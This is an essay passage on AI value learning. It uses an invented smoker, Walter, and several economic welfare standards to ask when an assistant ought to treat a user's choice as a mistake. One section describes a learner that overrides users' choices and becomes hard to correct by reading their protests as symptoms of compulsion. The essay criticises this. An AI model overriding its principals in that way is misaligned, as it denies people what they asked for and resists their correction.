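In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right target for alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which they can't always compare on one scale, and that it is unclear what it means to align an AI with a person whose preferences change or conflict between contexts. They propose that a general assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant that everyone affected negotiates and agrees on.

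This fits how people treat human helpers. A good secretary doesn't need a complete theory of her employer's welfare to know that she shouldn't hide his cigarettes or slip extra ones into his bag. But people would still disagree about whether a good assistant should order the cigarettes at midnight or remind the smoker of his promise, probably for the same reasons as the economists.

### A man who means it

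Walter, an invented 62-year-old, smokes a pack a day. He knows that smoking takes years off people's lives on average, plans to buy cigarettes with next month's groceries, and has turned down a deposit contract. He says calmly that he would rather have a shorter life with cigarettes than a longer one without.

None of the standards so far counts Walter's smoking as a mistake. He chooses it under all conditions, plans it in advance, endorses it on reflection and asks his assistant for it. Anyone who still calls it a mistake must think that a long life is better for him whether he wants it or not. That is a claim about what is good, and no amount of data about Walter supports or refutes it.

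Now suppose that when his brother died of lung cancer last year, Walter threw his cigarettes away, told his daughter that he had quit, and smoked nothing for two weeks. Then he started again, and today he says that he was frightened at the time and is thinking clearly now. Here the standards part:

| Standard | What it says about Walter's smoking |
|---|---|
| Choices that never conflict | No answer, because he has chosen both ways |
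| The same, after discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding | Better for him if grief distorted the two weeks, worse if nicotine distorts the rest of the year |
| Long-run criterion | Better for him, as he still plans it a month ahead |
| Gul and Pesendorfer's view | Better for him now, because he chooses it now |
| No inner rational agent | There may be no hidden preference to find |
| Reflective endorsement | Better for him, if his calm judgement counts for more than his judgement in grief |
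| Good assistant | Order the cigarettes, and be honest about the risk if he asks |

Most rows still favour letting Walter smoke, but the second depends entirely on which of his states someone calls distorted. A researcher who thought that cigarettes within reach are always a cue could discard nearly everything Walter has done for 40 years and keep only the two weeks.

If Walter at 18 had planned to stop by 30, counting only binding choices would favour the plan of an 18-year-old who had never tried to quit. Bernheim and Rangel soften this by noting that as time passes, other plans can also be optimal among those still open to him. It would be strange to hold Walter to a plan he made as a teenager, but it is also uncomfortable to say that he may overrule it because he has since used nicotine for 44 years.

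### Two ways to be wrong

A learner that mistakes errors for values gives cigarettes to a smoker who regrets smoking and fills Leo's feed with arguments. This leads to more of the same errors, which the learner counts as further evidence of values. A learner that mistakes values for errors takes Walter's cigarettes away, and it can become just as hard to correct. Once it models smokers as compelled, it can interpret Walter's protest as a symptom of compulsion, because a compelled smoker would protest too.

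A value learner that corrects mistakes would mostly override people with unusual values. It gets its idea of a mistake from the choices most people disown, so a mountaineer's decision to accept a real chance of dying, or a woman's decision to give away most of her savings, looks more like an error than a man's decision to buy a bigger car. Calling a choice a mistake also makes overriding it easier to accept. Infante and colleagues contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent is openly paternalistic and doesn't pretend that the child's wish for chocolate is an error of reasoning.

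The assistant can't avoid both risks, but it can weigh them. Suppose a man tells it at midnight to order cigarettes, and these made-up numbers measure how much each response would cost him:

| Response | Cost if he would rather not smoke | Cost if he is content to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Order now | 4 | 0 |
| Wait until morning | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 6 |

Ordering has the lowest expected loss if the chance that he would rather not smoke is below 25%, refusing is best above 83%, and waiting is best in between. If the assistant knows only that he smokes and that about 70% of smokers want to quit, it should wait. If it also knows that he puts cigarettes on next month's grocery list, as 80% of contented smokers do and 10% of those who want to quit, the chance that he would rather not smoke falls to about 23%, and it should order.

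This seems right for Walter, but only just, and it depends on how the two columns are scaled. They come from different utility functions, and no behaviour shows how many of a contented smoker's points equal one of a regretful smoker's. If every point in the first column counted double, the assistant should make Walter wait. Evidence can change the 23% only to the extent that the figure depends on facts about him, such as whether he has tried to quit. If two designers agree on all those facts but disagree about whether his calm or his grief counts, more data won't settle their disagreement.

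Some responses depend less on this. Waiting until morning does little harm to either man, and he can undo it, whereas a permanent refusal would be wrong for at least one of them. A cautious assistant could therefore prefer responses that the person can reverse, and refuse firmly only when he has asked it to.

### What asking can settle

The obvious remedy is to put the midnight question to the smoker on a calm afternoon and do what he says.

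Bernheim and Rangel show why this can't be a neutral test. The afternoon answer is a choice between choices, made at a distance from the cigarette. The dispute was over whether choices made at a distance deserve more weight than choices made on the spot, so using the afternoon answer to settle it assumes that they do. Asking him which of his two answers should count only adds a third, which he also gives at some particular time. Bernheim and Rangel see no logical place to stop asking, and the answers could even form a cycle.

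People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, as in the disease problem. People who are naive about their own temptations will say they don't need help, and someone whose chatbot has spent weeks agreeing with them may repeat the chatbot's opinions to it.

If the assistant asks the smoker and he tells it to make him wait, it has his permission and no longer has to claim to know his real preference. He can change the arrangement for tomorrow, and if it turns out badly he can blame himself rather than a designer's theory of addiction. Somebody has to rank this instruction against the one he gives at midnight, and the smoker has a better claim to do that than anyone else, even though putting this one first is arbitrary in Bernheim and Rangel's framework.

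People who can't answer are the hardest case. When nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of otherwise similar people instead. If Walter develops dementia, the men most like him in age and health will mostly have wanted to quit smoking. An assistant that relied on their choices would stop his cigarettes, unless it also kept a record of what he chose while he was well.
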